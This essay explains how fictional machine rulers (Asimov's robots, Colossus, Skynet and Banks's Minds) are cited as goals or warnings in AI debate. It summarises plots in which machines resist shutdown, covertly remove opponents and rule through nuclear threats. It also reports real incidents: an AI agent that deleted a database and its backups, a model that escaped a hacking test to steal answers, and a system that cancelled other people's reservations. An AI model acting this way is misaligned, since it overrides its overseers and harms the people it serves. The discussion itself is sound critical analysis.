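# Fictional AI Rulers as Goals and Warnings: How Technology Leaders, Safety Researchers and Policy Writers Cite the Culture, Asimov's Laws, Colossus and Skynet

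## Fictional machine rulers and how people cite them

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence often describe the future they want or fear by naming a machine from a novel or film. In November 2023, at the close of the first AI Safety Summit, Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX and the AI company xAI, held a public conversation with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Sunak asked what AI would do to people's jobs. Musk replied that eventually nobody would need a job, and he called Iain M. Banks's Culture books "by far, the best envisioning of an AI future", according to the transcript published by Skeptic magazine.

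He did not describe the books, so a listener who had never read Banks would have learned only that they show a fairly utopian future. The Culture is a moneyless spacefaring society run largely by machines far cleverer than its citizens. Citing a story in this way saves a speaker a lot of explaining but can leave the audience to guess who would hold power in the future being described. The fictional machines that people cite most often differ widely in how much power they hold.

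### Genies and sovereigns

In the same answer, Musk compared AI to a magic genie that grants as many wishes as its owner likes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the usual terms for the difference between a genie and the machines of the Culture. Bostrom sorts superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, into "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad and possibly very long-range objectives under an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world", a phrase that a blog's chapter summary, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 10* (2020), quotes from the book.

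A genie told to cure a disease works out a treatment, delivers it and stops. A sovereign given the general task of keeping people healthy might, without further orders, start with the same disease, move on to what people eat, and then redesign the roads.

An AI can be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense without ruling anybody. Katja Grace points out in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* that an AI doing an office job on its own initiative would qualify. Discussing fictional rulers requires a narrower definition, in which a sovereign AI acts on its own judgment and has lasting authority over people.

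Even so, Bostrom thinks each caste could more or less imitate the others, so they differ in how people try to control them but hardly at all in what they could ultimately do. A genie ordered to "run the economy well until I tell you otherwise" is a sovereign for most practical purposes.

*Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people generally, intend), gives several reasons to expect that a genie would be easier to build safely than a sovereign. A genie can ask its user when an order is ambiguous. It needs only as much power as its task requires, and the task ends. Describing a safe cure for cancer would be hard, but it should be easier than describing everything people value. The drawback is moral hazard, because whoever commands a genie is tempted to misuse it for as long as it is in use, while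 with a sovereign the temptation comes chiefly during development, before anyone has special power over the rest.

Bostrom does not consider the ranking obvious either, partly because a genie may make everything depend on one person. He also suggests that a genie or a sovereign could describe the results of a plan before acting. Grace doubts that this preview would help much in the worst case. If an AI has mistaken its user's values without detecting the error, it cannot identify which details of the plan to point out.

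The AI Musk describes now looks more like a sovereign than a genie. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), the editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. He thought it unlikely that they still would be. He compared humans to chimpanzees, saying it is hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge if AI surpasses people by more than people surpass chimpanzees.

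In current policy papers, "sovereign AI" usually means a nation's own AI capacity. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies that improve a country's ability to make independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure. The United Kingdom has a Sovereign AI Unit backed by £500 million, and Chile and Taiwan are paying for homegrown open-source models, according to *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Companies also use the phrase, often for running AI on their own premises without depending on a vendor. Governments that pursue sovereign AI want more say over AI, which is nearly the opposite of the fictional sense above, in which the AI rules over the government.

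### The works

Four bodies of fiction account for most of the citations that follow.

- **Asimov's robots.** Isaac Asimov, an American writer, first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in a story of 1942. His robots are manufactured workers whose built-in rules, in order of rank, forbid them to harm humans, make them obey humans and make them protect themselves.
- **Colossus.** The British author D. F. Jones published the novel *Colossus* in 1966, and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* followed in 1970. Colossus is a computer that takes over the world after the United States gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles.
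- **Skynet.** James Cameron's film *The Terminator* introduced Skynet in 1984. It is a military AI that tries to exterminate humanity.
- **The Minds.** Iain M. Banks, a Scottish novelist, published the ten volumes of the Culture series between 1987 and 2012. The Minds are the superintelligent machines that run the Culture's ships and habitats.

Only some of these machines are sovereigns in the narrow sense. Asimov's early robots take orders, so they are closer to genies, though some of his later machines go further. Skynet acts on its own judgment but tries to kill people, so "ruler" fits it only loosely. Colossus and the Minds govern. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, writes flatly that the Minds "rule" the Culture, and most of the argument over Banks is about how much their rule should worry people.

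### Goals, warnings and names

Like Musk in his remark to Sunak, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has presented a fictional society as a goal. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026), a critical study by two literary scholars, quotes him calling the Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future", where AGI means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. Someone who cites a story as a goal makes a commitment, if a vague one, so it is fair to ask which parts of the society the speaker wants and whether those include government by machines.

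Other people cite fictional machines as warnings of outcomes to avoid, and some draw such warnings from stories outside the four works. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, compare three recent incidents to old tales of wishes, which they read as being about the gap between what a person asks for and what the person meant. In the first, an AI agent ran into a problem during a routine task and ended up deleting a company's database and all its backups. In the second, an unreleased OpenAI model that had been given a hacking test got out onto the open internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. In the third, a system got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The tales give readers a familiar pattern, but the warning would be much weaker without the incidents, which show that real systems can behave that way.

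Some people cite fictional machine rulers without making an argument. "Skynet" is often shorthand for any alarming military AI, and the person who says it may have no view on the films. Product names also belong in this group. In September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips for training AI models. Jon Peddie, in *xAI supercomputer lights up*, went straight from the launch to Jones's novel, as though the fiction had come true. TechRadar's *xAI cluster is now the most powerful AI training system* was more careful, saying that Musk might have intended the reference, or might not have known of the book and film and simply wanted a word for something huge. The name could also refer to the Colossus computer that British codebreakers used at Bletchley Park in the Second World War. Without a statement from xAI, the name is poor evidence of what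 the company wants its machines to do.

The same caution applies to names whose source is certain. Boucher and McAvan report that Musk's family office is registered as Excession, the title of a Culture novel. The name is good evidence that he likes the book, but his statements about AI are a better guide to whether he wants to live under the Minds.

People can cite the same fictional work for different purposes. One speaker can cite Colossus as a warning, another can use its name for a data center, and a third could in principle defend its rule as worth accepting for the sake of peace. Readers have to judge the purpose from what the speaker says, and sometimes the speaker says too little for them to tell.

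### How a citation goes wrong

The simplest mistake in citing these stories is to misstate the plot. A general might tell an audience, for example, that Colossus seized America's missiles by force. In the story the government hands them over, and that decision is what the story warns against, but the audience would leave worried about break-ins. Critics make factual mistakes too. Boucher and McAvan write that Musk named two rockets after spaceships in *Excession*. Their argument doesn't depend on this detail, but the names belong to SpaceX's floating landing platforms, and Banks used them for ships in an earlier novel, *The Player of Games*.

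A citation can also get every stated fact right and leave out a feature that matters. For example, an executive might promise customers the leisure of the Culture with people firmly in charge, and never mention the Minds, the AIs that govern it. Every short citation omits nearly everything, so an omission matters only if the missing feature would change the listener's view of the claim. A talk about jobs can skip the Culture's fashions with little loss, but one about who will control AI needs to mention how the Culture is governed.

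Sometimes a speaker presents as attractive what the author wrote as a disaster, or the reverse. A hypothetical example is a weapons company that praises *The Terminator* for showing how well automated command could work. The best-known complaint about such reversals is a joke, repeated by the novelist Charles Stross and quoted by Boucher and McAvan, in which an author invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale and a technology company proudly announces that it has built one. Boucher and McAvan report that commentators generally agree that technology billionaires have misread their science fiction by turning dystopias into utopias. That may be fair for some books, but it is a poor fit for Banks, whose novels present the Culture as a utopia. A critic who thinks the founders have misread him will usually need one of the other complaints.

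The last kind of error can occur even when the citation is accurate. An official who argues that a military AI will turn on its makers because Skynet did describes the film correctly but gives no evidence about military AI. Treating events in a story as evidence of what is likely in reality is called fictional evidence. Skynet attacks because a screenwriter needed an enemy. Citing hopeful stories can be the same error, since Banks chose to make the Minds treat people well. Ferguson makes this point against Musk by listing what Banks had to assume: that AI brings limitless material abundance, that its priorities match those of a great many species, that travel between galaxies is possible, and that the universe is full of life capable of building civilizations. Ferguson finds the first two very unlikely. Even a reader who disagrees with him about both can accept that ten novels are not evidence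 for either.

Fiction can still help people think about AI. Ferguson himself holds that nobody can understand AI's possible effects without reading science fiction, because stories show the range of outcomes people can imagine. A story can suggest a possible outcome, but estimating its probability requires other evidence, such as experiments or the record of what existing systems do.

Calling a citation of a novel a "misreading" requires a stated standard, because an author's opinions and the text can differ. Boucher and McAvan cite the journalist Constance Grady, who describes Banks as a socialist and an avowed hater of the super-rich, and Ferguson adds that he came out for the Scottish Socialist Party in 2002. Billionaires' admiration for his novels looks like a mistake when judged against his beliefs, but it is harder to judge against the novels themselves. Boucher and McAvan argue that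 the books present an anarchist utopia beyond capitalism but also make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf without politics, which is convenient for people building such systems. Other critics they mention see a fine balance between utopia and dystopia. Sharing Banks's politics is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for describing the Minds accurately.

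## 1942 to 2009: Asimov's laws as stories and as a design

Two claims about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics are common, and judging by his essays and stories, each is about half right. The first is that the laws already settle how intelligent machines should behave. People often say this when they learn that some philosophers study the question, and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson reports that reaction and argues against it in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*. The second is that Asimov wrote the laws only to show that rules for robots fail.

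### The laws and their ranking

In plain words, the Three Laws of Robotics are these:

1. A robot may not injure a person or, by failing to act, let a person come to harm.
2. A robot must obey people's orders unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov worked out his laws of robotics in 1940 with the science fiction editor John W. Campbell, according to Roger Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), a two-part study for computer professionals. According to the *Laws of Robotics* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" (May 1941), and the full set followed in "Runaround" (March 1942).

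The ranking of the laws matters as much as their wording. A robot refuses an order to strangle someone because the First Law outranks the Second, but it has to obey an order to take itself apart because obedience outranks survival. Asimov's fictional engineers build these priorities into the robot's "positronic" brain, so it doesn't decide whether to follow them. The problems in the stories nearly always come from how robots apply the laws.

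### Why Speedy runs in circles

Asimov's *Runaround* (1942) takes place on Mercury, where two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, send a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. When he doesn't come back, they find him circling the pool and singing Gilbert and Sullivan. Shmoop's *I, Robot "Runaround" Summary* explains that the men gave the order casually, so the Second Law affects him only weakly. His makers had also given him an unusually strong Third Law, and there is something dangerous near the pool.

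Invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a strength of 2 wherever he stands, and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 20 divided by his distance from the pool in meters. At 20 meters the push is 1, so the pull is stronger and he walks toward the pool. At 5 meters the push is 4, so he backs off. At 10 meters both are 2, so he can wander around the pool at that distance but has no reason to move closer or farther away.

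Powell and Donovan first try to drive Speedy back to them by using chemicals to create an extra hazard. In the illustration, that might raise the 20 to 30, which only moves the balance point from 10 meters out to 15, and Speedy keeps circling. A much firmer order would have prevented the trouble, since a pull of 20 would have taken him to within a meter of the pool. But by now he answers the men with nonsense.

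So Powell walks out into heat that would kill him, which triggers the First Law, far stronger than the other two. If a person in danger exerts a pull of 1,000, a push of 2 or even 20 makes no difference. Speedy breaks out of his circle and carries Powell to safety.

Popular retellings often get this wrong. Vanderbilt University Libraries' exhibition caption *Runaround* describes a conflict between preserving human life and self-preservation, which makes the First Law the cause of the deadlock when it actually resolves it. In a Robohub article arguing that the laws are a poor ethical basis for robots, the men tell Speedy that they will die unless he fetches the selenium. In the story, Powell just puts himself in danger where the robot can see him.

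A reader could not predict this from the text of the laws alone. Under a strict ranking, the Second Law would override the Third however casually a person gave the order, and Speedy would walk straight to the pool. Asimov's robots respond to the laws as forces of varying strength, and the ranking describes how those strengths usually compare. An engineer who wanted to copy the laws would also have to choose the strengths, which the text doesn't specify. Clarke notes that in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983) the robots on some planets have a stronger Third Law and will question an order to destroy themselves. The deadlock in Asimov's best-known robot story is probably the easiest fault to repair. In the same 1983 novel, a robot facing two equally bad options picks one unpredictably and sticks to it.

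### How obedient robots end up governing

None of the three laws mentions government, but the First Law could lead a robot to govern because it forbids letting people come to harm through inaction. Without that clause, a robot could stand by while people hurt themselves. Asimov's robots have to step in whenever they foresee harm, even when people order them to stop, because the First Law outranks the Second. Such cases are rare for a household robot but constant for a machine that plans an economy, since almost any plan leaves somebody worse off. If the machine forecasts better than the officials it serves, the First Law gives it a reason to override them.

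"Reason" (1941) has a small version of this. A robot running an energy beam decides it is a superior being and shuts two engineers out of the control room. It holds the beam steadier than they could, which keeps people safe, and the engineers end up leaving it in charge.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the same reasoning applies to the whole planet. In 2052, computers called the Machines run the world economy. They have eliminated famine and unemployment but are starting to glitch (Deseret News, 2026). Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, takes small errors he has found to Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist. She works out that the errors are deliberate. Some managers who belong to a movement opposed to the Machines have been ignoring their advice, and the Machines have arranged minor setbacks that cost these managers their positions. In her account, the Machines apply the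 First Law to humanity as a whole. Because humanity needs the Machines, they must protect themselves from anyone who might shut them down. They can harm an individual only slightly, and only "to save a greater number".

The Machines formally only give advice, which would make them oracles in Bostrom's scheme. But in practice they govern, because nearly everyone follows the advice and the Machines plan around those who don't.

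Byerley is horrified. Calvin thinks the arrangement may be wonderful because it has made war avoidable, and she says people never controlled the economic forces that ruled them. The public doesn't know about the arrangement, so it has no say. Asimov gives Calvin the last word without really answering Byerley, so people who cite the story can quote Calvin to present it as a goal or Byerley to present it as a warning.

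Clarke slightly misreads this story. He writes that the Machines make deliberate errors so that people will think them fallible and still feel needed. Calvin does say that the Machines keep quiet about their purposes to spare human pride, but they make the errors for a much more sinister reason, to remove their opponents.

Thirty-five years later Asimov turned Calvin's interpretation into a law. In *Robots and Empire* (1985) the robot Daneel Olivaw proposes that robots must not harm humanity as a whole, through action or inaction. He calls this the Zeroth Law because it ranks above the First, and each of the older laws gains an exception for cases where it conflicts with the new one.

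A human roboticist objects at once that nobody can point to humanity the way they can point to an injured person. Daneel's companion Giskard, a telepathic robot, worries that the new law deals in "vague groups and probabilities", while the First Law dealt in individuals. His worry proves justified near the end, when he lets a plan to make Earth slowly radioactive go ahead without either robot asking the people who live there. He expects that people forced off the planet will settle the galaxy and be better off for it, but he can't be certain, and the strain of the decision destroys his brain. Daneel still believes in the law and survives to apply it.

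In 1950 at least one human, Calvin, understood what the machines were doing and approved, but in the 1985 novel the decisive approval comes from a robot. Clarke says the Zeroth Law makes robots paternalistic, and he quotes their conclusion that choosing among humans is not enough and that "we must be able to shape". He goes too far when he adds that the robots eventually define humanity as themselves alone. That fits "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), in which two robots judge each other to be the fittest humans available, but the robots of the 1985 novel define humanity as all members of the species *Homo sapiens*, in a line that Clarke himself quotes.

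### What Asimov expected of the laws

Asimov began writing about robots because he was bored with the standard plot, in which a robot destroys its creator. His own robots were "machines designed by engineers", in a phrase Clarke quotes. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he wrote that a robot should meet safety standards "as any other machine should".

Asimov was more explicit a year later in *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), a guest commentary in the home-computing magazine Compute! People often asked him whether his laws would govern real robots once robots could choose among different courses of action, and he said they would. He thought the laws already applied to every ordinary tool, which ought to be safe, do its job and stay in one piece. He considered them the only rational way to deal with robots, but added sadly that people are not always rational.

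That essay and many of the plots suggest that he meant the laws as more than a demonstration of failure. In "Robbie", his first robot story, a robot saves a girl by snatching her out of the path of a tractor. In "Runaround", the First Law makes a robot rescue Powell. Asimov's robots get stuck, tell people what they want to hear and take orders too literally, but they seldom turn on anyone, and the human troubleshooters usually find the cause.

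He also knew the laws' weak points better than most of his critics. He said their 61 words contained "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying him with plots. HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) recounts how a detective in *The Naked Sun* (1957) describes a way to commit a crime with two innocent robots. One poisons an arrow without knowing that the substance is poison, and the other hands the arrow to a boy. A character in the novel complains that the First Law really forbids a robot only to do what it *knows* will injure someone. Asimov seems to have viewed the laws as an engineer might view a standard, believing they were right but expecting trouble in meeting them.

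The essays give less support to the claim that the laws are a usable safety design. "Tools should be safe" is a requirement, and a designer still has to find a way to meet it. In the stories, an imaginary brain meets it by recognizing people, foreseeing harm and comparing one harm with another. In *On Laws of Robotics* (1991), the novelist Robert J. Sawyer told readers who thought the laws were guiding AI research that no existing computer or robot had even the rudiments of them.

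### Harm, conflicting people and inaction

Clarke treated the stories as a long thought experiment about a design and sorted the faults that Asimov had found in it. Many come from the word "harm". In "Liar!" a mind-reading robot realizes that the truth hurts people's feelings, counts that as injury, and tells everyone what they hope to hear. Another robot could reasonably decide that hurt feelings are not harm, since the First Law does not distinguish a broken arm from a disappointment. Nor does it distinguish a small chance of death from a certain bruise. The term "human being" is also unclear. In *Robots and Empire* the builders of some robots define humans narrowly, by accent, which leaves the robots free to attack people who speak differently.

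Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher and a critic of the laws, partly answers the argument that a vague word ruins the whole scheme. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) points out that asking "what if the AI takes this word to mean something horrible?" makes sense only because speaker and audience already agree on what is horrible. People cross the street every day without fearing that they will take "cross" to mean "pave over". If a machine could acquire the understanding that people use to make such judgments, it would not need a watertight definition of harm. This reply does not resolve the hard cases on which people themselves disagree.

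The laws also do not resolve conflicts between people. When two people give contradictory orders with equal force, a robot in the later novels can freeze, a condition Asimov called "roblock". When one person attacks another, the First Law protects both, so a robot might hold back a victim who is fighting to get free. The Second Law gives the owner no priority over a stranger, a child or a criminal. Clarke sees some merit in treating people as equals this way, whereas real computer systems serve whoever pays for them. But this would not work in a hospital or a bank, where one visitor's order could cancel another's.

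When they cannot protect everyone, several of Asimov's robots choose by counting lives. One story explains that judging people's talent or usefulness would take too long for the robot to act in time. Counting settles many emergencies, but it also led the Machines from protecting individuals to managing populations.

The First Law's rule about inaction causes trouble whether a designer keeps it or drops it. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people have to work briefly near gamma rays that do them little harm, and robots keep dragging them out. The managers therefore order some robots without that rule. Calvin, a robopsychologist, explains that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man if it knew it was quick enough to catch the weight, because letting go would not in itself injure him. Once the weight was falling, the robot would have no duty to catch it.

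Clarke tried to write down the extra rules that the stories take for granted. Under these rules, a robot must not act unless the laws govern its actions, must do the job it was built for, and must not help make a robot that lacks the laws. He also added rules for robots that supervise other robots. The resulting seven laws lacked the simplicity that made the original three attractive.

He concludes that Asimov's stories "disprove the contention that he began with", because no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. That conclusion is too strong, because it treats invented failures as evidence about real machines. But a story can show a case for which the rules give no answer, such as two people giving a robot contradictory orders. The rules leave that case unresolved whether or not anyone ever builds a positronic brain. Laboratories have begun giving robots' AI models written rules, called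 robot constitutions, and anyone who writes one has to deal with the same case.

### Control, good will and slavery

Yudkowsky's main objection would apply even if every term in the laws were perfectly defined. He called the laws a "blatantly anthropomorphic literary device" and thought they started from the wrong attitude. If a designer imposes a rule that an AI's other goals don't support, the AI has reason to find ways around it. The designer then adds an inhibition to protect the rule and another to protect the inhibition, and soon has to fear every improvement in the AI's ability to think. Yudkowsky called this the "Adversarial Swamp". He wanted designers to build an AI that would choose to be kind, so that it would help repair its own safeguards.

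The objection is stronger against rules added to a mind that wants something else than against Asimov's robots, most of whom want nothing that the First Law forbids. Speedy doesn't resent the law that sends him to rescue Powell. Clarke quotes another writer's remark that breaking the laws should never even enter a robot's mind, which is close to the kind of will Yudkowsky asked for. The Second Law is harder to defend, because a kind machine would have to obey cruel or foolish orders that happened to hurt nobody. Good will also doesn't settle who should be in charge, since the Machines take control precisely because they want what is good for humanity.

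Anderson argues that it would be immoral to build the Three Laws into a machine that had the feelings and self-awareness of Andrew, the robot in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). Andrew spends two hundred years trying to win acceptance as a human being. Early in that struggle, some bullies order him to undress and then to take himself apart. The Second Law makes him obey, and he can't resist without risking injury to them, which the First Law forbids. Only the arrival of a human friend saves him.

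She then supposes that real robots have no moral standing, and borrows Immanuel Kant's argument that people who are cruel to animals become callous toward other people. She argues that laws letting people abuse humanlike machines could have the same effect, and notes that the bullies in the story go on to insult Andrew's rescuer. But Asimov invented the scene, so it illustrates her worry without being evidence for it. She concedes in a note to the journal version of her paper (2008) that, strictly speaking, the laws place no permissions or obligations on people. A society could keep all three laws and still make it a crime to torment robots.

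Anderson also claims that Asimov rejected his own laws in this story. Asimov certainly made the reader feel that Andrew deserved freedom, but five years later he recommended the laws in *Compute!* as the rational way to deal with robots. The two positions are consistent if he thought the laws were right for tools and wrong for anyone like Andrew.

She proposes starting with machines that advise people on ethical problems and leave the decision to them. Such a machine would weigh several duties, none of them absolute, and learn how to balance them from experts' judgments about particular cases. This avoids both the fixed ranking and the question of the machine's own rights. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" were also advisers, and people kept the formal power to ignore them, which suggests that people stay in charge only if they can still judge the advice.

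### Who answers for the robot

*Beyond Asimov* (Murphy and Woods, 2009) shifted the argument from robots to the people who build and run them. Robin Murphy worked on rescue robots, and David Woods studied how people and automated systems fail together. They thought the worst feature of the First Law was that it makes the robot responsible for safety. In law a robot is a product, so when it hurts someone, investigators look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to stop it. Saying that the robot "broke the First Law" would give all of those people an excuse.

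They also argued that robots of the time could not follow the laws because they could not reliably recognize people or understand open-ended speech. Current language models handle ordinary conversation well, so the point about speech is out of date, but the point about liability doesn't depend on what robots can do.

Their replacement laws keep Asimov's numbering. Under the first, people may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". Under the second, a robot must respond to people according to their roles, so it might ignore a hacker and ask a junior employee to have a superior confirm an order. Under the third, designers must give a robot enough independence to protect itself, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control and does not conflict with the first two laws.

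Some of Murphy and Woods's proposals are mundane, such as having robots carry recorders like an aircraft's black box and return home when they lose their radio signal. They mention a Carnegie Mellon team that set out in 1995 to drive a car autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permissions and was stopped in Kansas. Moral reasoning in the car would not have solved the permissions problem. British research councils soon took a similar position in official principles that held people responsible, never robots.

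Murphy wrote in CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009) that the hate mail had already started. Asimov's defenders could fairly point out that in most of his stories the manufacturer leases its robots and never sells them, so, as Clarke observed, it is easy to say who is liable when one does damage. Asimov's fictional society assigns responsibility through contracts and company policy, which people leave out when they quote only the laws.

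The replacement laws don't always put a person in control either. Murphy and Woods accept that an aircraft's software may sometimes refuse a pilot's command when there is no time for the pilot to react safely. They expect designers to identify such situations in advance and plan how control will pass between pilot and machine. That planning is reasonable for a cockpit, where engineers understand the system, but it would have been little use to Byerley, whose Machines had grown so complex that, in Calvin's words, "we can no longer understand our own creations".

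## 1966 to 1991: Colossus and Skynet, computers given the weapons

Unlike Asimov's Machines, which govern through advice, Colossus, in Jones's novel and the film based on it, governs by threatening to launch nuclear missiles at people who disobey. The American president announces to the world, as good news, that Colossus has been given control of those missiles.

### Why Colossus has no off switch

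In the film, the president argues that everyone makes mistakes and that nuclear weapons have made those mistakes too dangerous. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020), a fan's blog, transcribes much of his speech. He says Colossus can absorb more information than any human genius and has no fear, hatred or envy to distort its judgment. It will decide on its own whether an attack is coming and how to respond. He assures the public that it cannot act unless there is a threat. Colossus took control of the missiles at three o'clock that morning, before the public heard the speech.

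Charles Forbin, the chief designer, then explains that no human being can touch Colossus, which sits deep inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and defenses. An off switch would defeat the purpose of building it, because a panicking president or a Soviet agent who reached the controls could shut it down, and the country's defense would again depend on human judgment.

*Evil AI @ The Movies* (Pynadath, 2007), a humorous column by an AI researcher, compares Colossus with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL belongs to a space program and an astronaut can shut down its higher functions, whereas Colossus belongs to a military program whose planners feared other people more than their own technology. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a design critic's review, calls the lack of an off switch the one unbelievable part of the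 plot, because somebody should have decided in advance who could stop the machine and when. That is good advice for engineers, but anyone able to stop Colossus could also make the kind of mistake it was built to prevent.

Jones's novel makes the decision look more reckless. Forbin tells the president he has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the president is glad to be rid of the burden and dismisses them.

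### From a data link to world control

Soon after the announcement, Colossus reports that there is another system. The Soviet Union has built a similar computer called Guardian, which the CIA had failed to identify. Colossus then demands a link to Guardian, although nobody programmed it to do so. Forbin refuses at first, but the president later agrees, hoping to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The computers start with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour, and settle on a language that no human can read.

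Both governments worry that the machines are trading secrets, so they cut the link. The Americans reason that giving in now would make it much harder to stand firm later. Colossus answers, "Action will be taken!" It launches a missile at a Siberian oil complex, and Guardian launches one at an air base in Texas. The two leaders hurry to restore the connection. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the Soviets reconnect too late to save the oil complex and a nearby town. The American public hears that a missile test went wrong, and the Soviet government blames a meteorite.

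After that, the computers enforce most of their demands by threatening cities. Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer to stop the computers from destroying Moscow. Forbin, under constant surveillance, persuades Colossus to let him spend nights unobserved with a colleague, Cleo Markham, who poses as his mistress and carries messages. His team tries to overload Colossus with a disguised test program, and Colossus has two of its members executed. Technicians start replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes during maintenance. Colossus notices but lets them carry on until its broadcast to the world, when it detonates two missiles at their bases as punishment.

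In that broadcast, which TCM's *The Forbin Project* quotes at length, Colossus offers a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied death". It admits killing thousands and says this will save millions later. It says that war is over and that famine, overpopulation and disease will also end under its absolute authority. It calls freedom an illusion and says people lose only "the emotion of pride". Colossus tells Forbin that he will come to love it, and he replies, "Never!"

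The novel differs in some of these details. Both computers destroy the missiles once the leaders give in, but the explosions still kill thousands. Colossus later punishes sabotage by firing a missile at Los Angeles. Forbin's last word is a doubtful "Never?"

### Whether Colossus does its job

SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes a computer that "develops ambitions of its own". The Next Reel's *Colossus*, the notes to a film podcast, takes nearly the opposite view, that the machine is frightening because it never malfunctions. The dialogue mostly supports the podcast. In a line quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*, the computer says, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." Even its promises about famine come from its makers. The president had said that once there was peace, humanity could work on ending famine and suffering and bring about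 "the human millennium". Colossus repeats the phrase in its broadcast but puts itself in charge of the work.

Still, Forbin had described a narrower job, defending the United States, and a computer that kept to that job would not blow up an American missile site. Colossus keeps the goal of peace but no longer serves one country, and it treats human control of weapons on either side as the threat. It pursues the purpose its makers gave it, but by methods they never approved and against their current orders.

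Sci-fi Interfaces explains Colossus's behavior through instrumental convergence, the idea in AI safety that capable AIs with very different goals have reasons to seek some of the same things, such as resources, better hardware and protection from interference. If Colossus wants to prevent war permanently, joining with Guardian removes the rival arsenal, and watching Forbin exposes plots. It also orders people to move half a million residents off Crete and build a larger computer there, which will make it harder to outwit. Colossus could have reason to take each of these steps without valuing power for its own sake. Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, similarly describes a machine that comes to need absolute power over people to keep the peace.

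This is why commentator John W. Little's post *Colossus* calls the film prescient about alignment and the problem of controlling AI. The film lays out the argument clearly, but as fiction it can't show how real systems would behave.

Pynadath jokes that Colossus hardly needs its intelligence, because a computer with the world's nuclear arsenal could get the same results from a single rule to bomb anyone who refuses a demand. He has a point about where the danger comes from. Colossus needs its intelligence to find Guardian and see through the sabotage, but people obey it because of the missiles, which it had from the start.

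### Skynet's two origin stories

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back in time from 2029, explains Skynet. Campo quotes his speech at the top of the notes to *Do AIs Use Nukes 95% of the Time?*, a history podcast. Reese says new defense computers were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". In his account, the system got smart, saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided on extermination in a microsecond. He mentions no provocation, but he says "They say", so he is repeating what other people told him.

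*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives a fuller account through a Terminator, one of Skynet's humanlike killing machines, which the human resistance has captured and reprogrammed as a bodyguard. A company called Cyberdyne supplies computers that fly American bombers without crews and with a perfect record. The government then funds Skynet, which goes online on August 4, 1997, and removes human decisions from strategic defense. Skynet learns very quickly and becomes self-aware on August 29. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet then launches missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America, and three billion people die.

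Retellings often omit the attempt to shut Skynet down. *James Cameron tried to warn us*, an Associated Press article (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), includes the dates, the strike on Russia and the death toll from the second film, but describes Skynet becoming self-aware and attacking without mentioning its operators. In the film, Skynet attacks when people try to turn it off, after they have given it the means to destroy them.

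The two accounts can both be true. Reese may never have heard about the attempt to shut Skynet down, and that attempt would explain why Skynet counted its own side as a threat. But the 1984 film suits a warning that an AI will turn on people without provocation, while the 1991 film better suits one about AI that resists shutdown.

The second film also has people trying to prevent the war. Miles Dyson, a Cyberdyne engineer, has been working from a chip left behind by the first film's Terminator, without knowing where it came from. When he learns what his research will lead to, he helps destroy it. He acts years before Skynet has any missiles, the only stage in either film when anyone could stop it without a war.

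### Governing people and exterminating them

Colossus wants people alive and obedient. It gives them orders, punishes them, and tells them what they will get in return. Skynet does not govern anybody, and it makes no promises and offers no terms that people could accept, though Reese describes camps in which the machines kept some prisoners alive to load bodies for disposal.

People often blur this difference. Far Out's *James Cameron is now nervous that 'The Terminator' could come true* says that Skynet sends Terminators through time to ensure its "domination", a word that suits Colossus much better. An essay titled *Colossus*, on a University of Southern California site, makes a different mistake in saying that Colossus destroys the Soviet computer after their data banks merge, which sounds like an American victory. In the film, the two computers become one system that speaks for both,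 and both governments lose.

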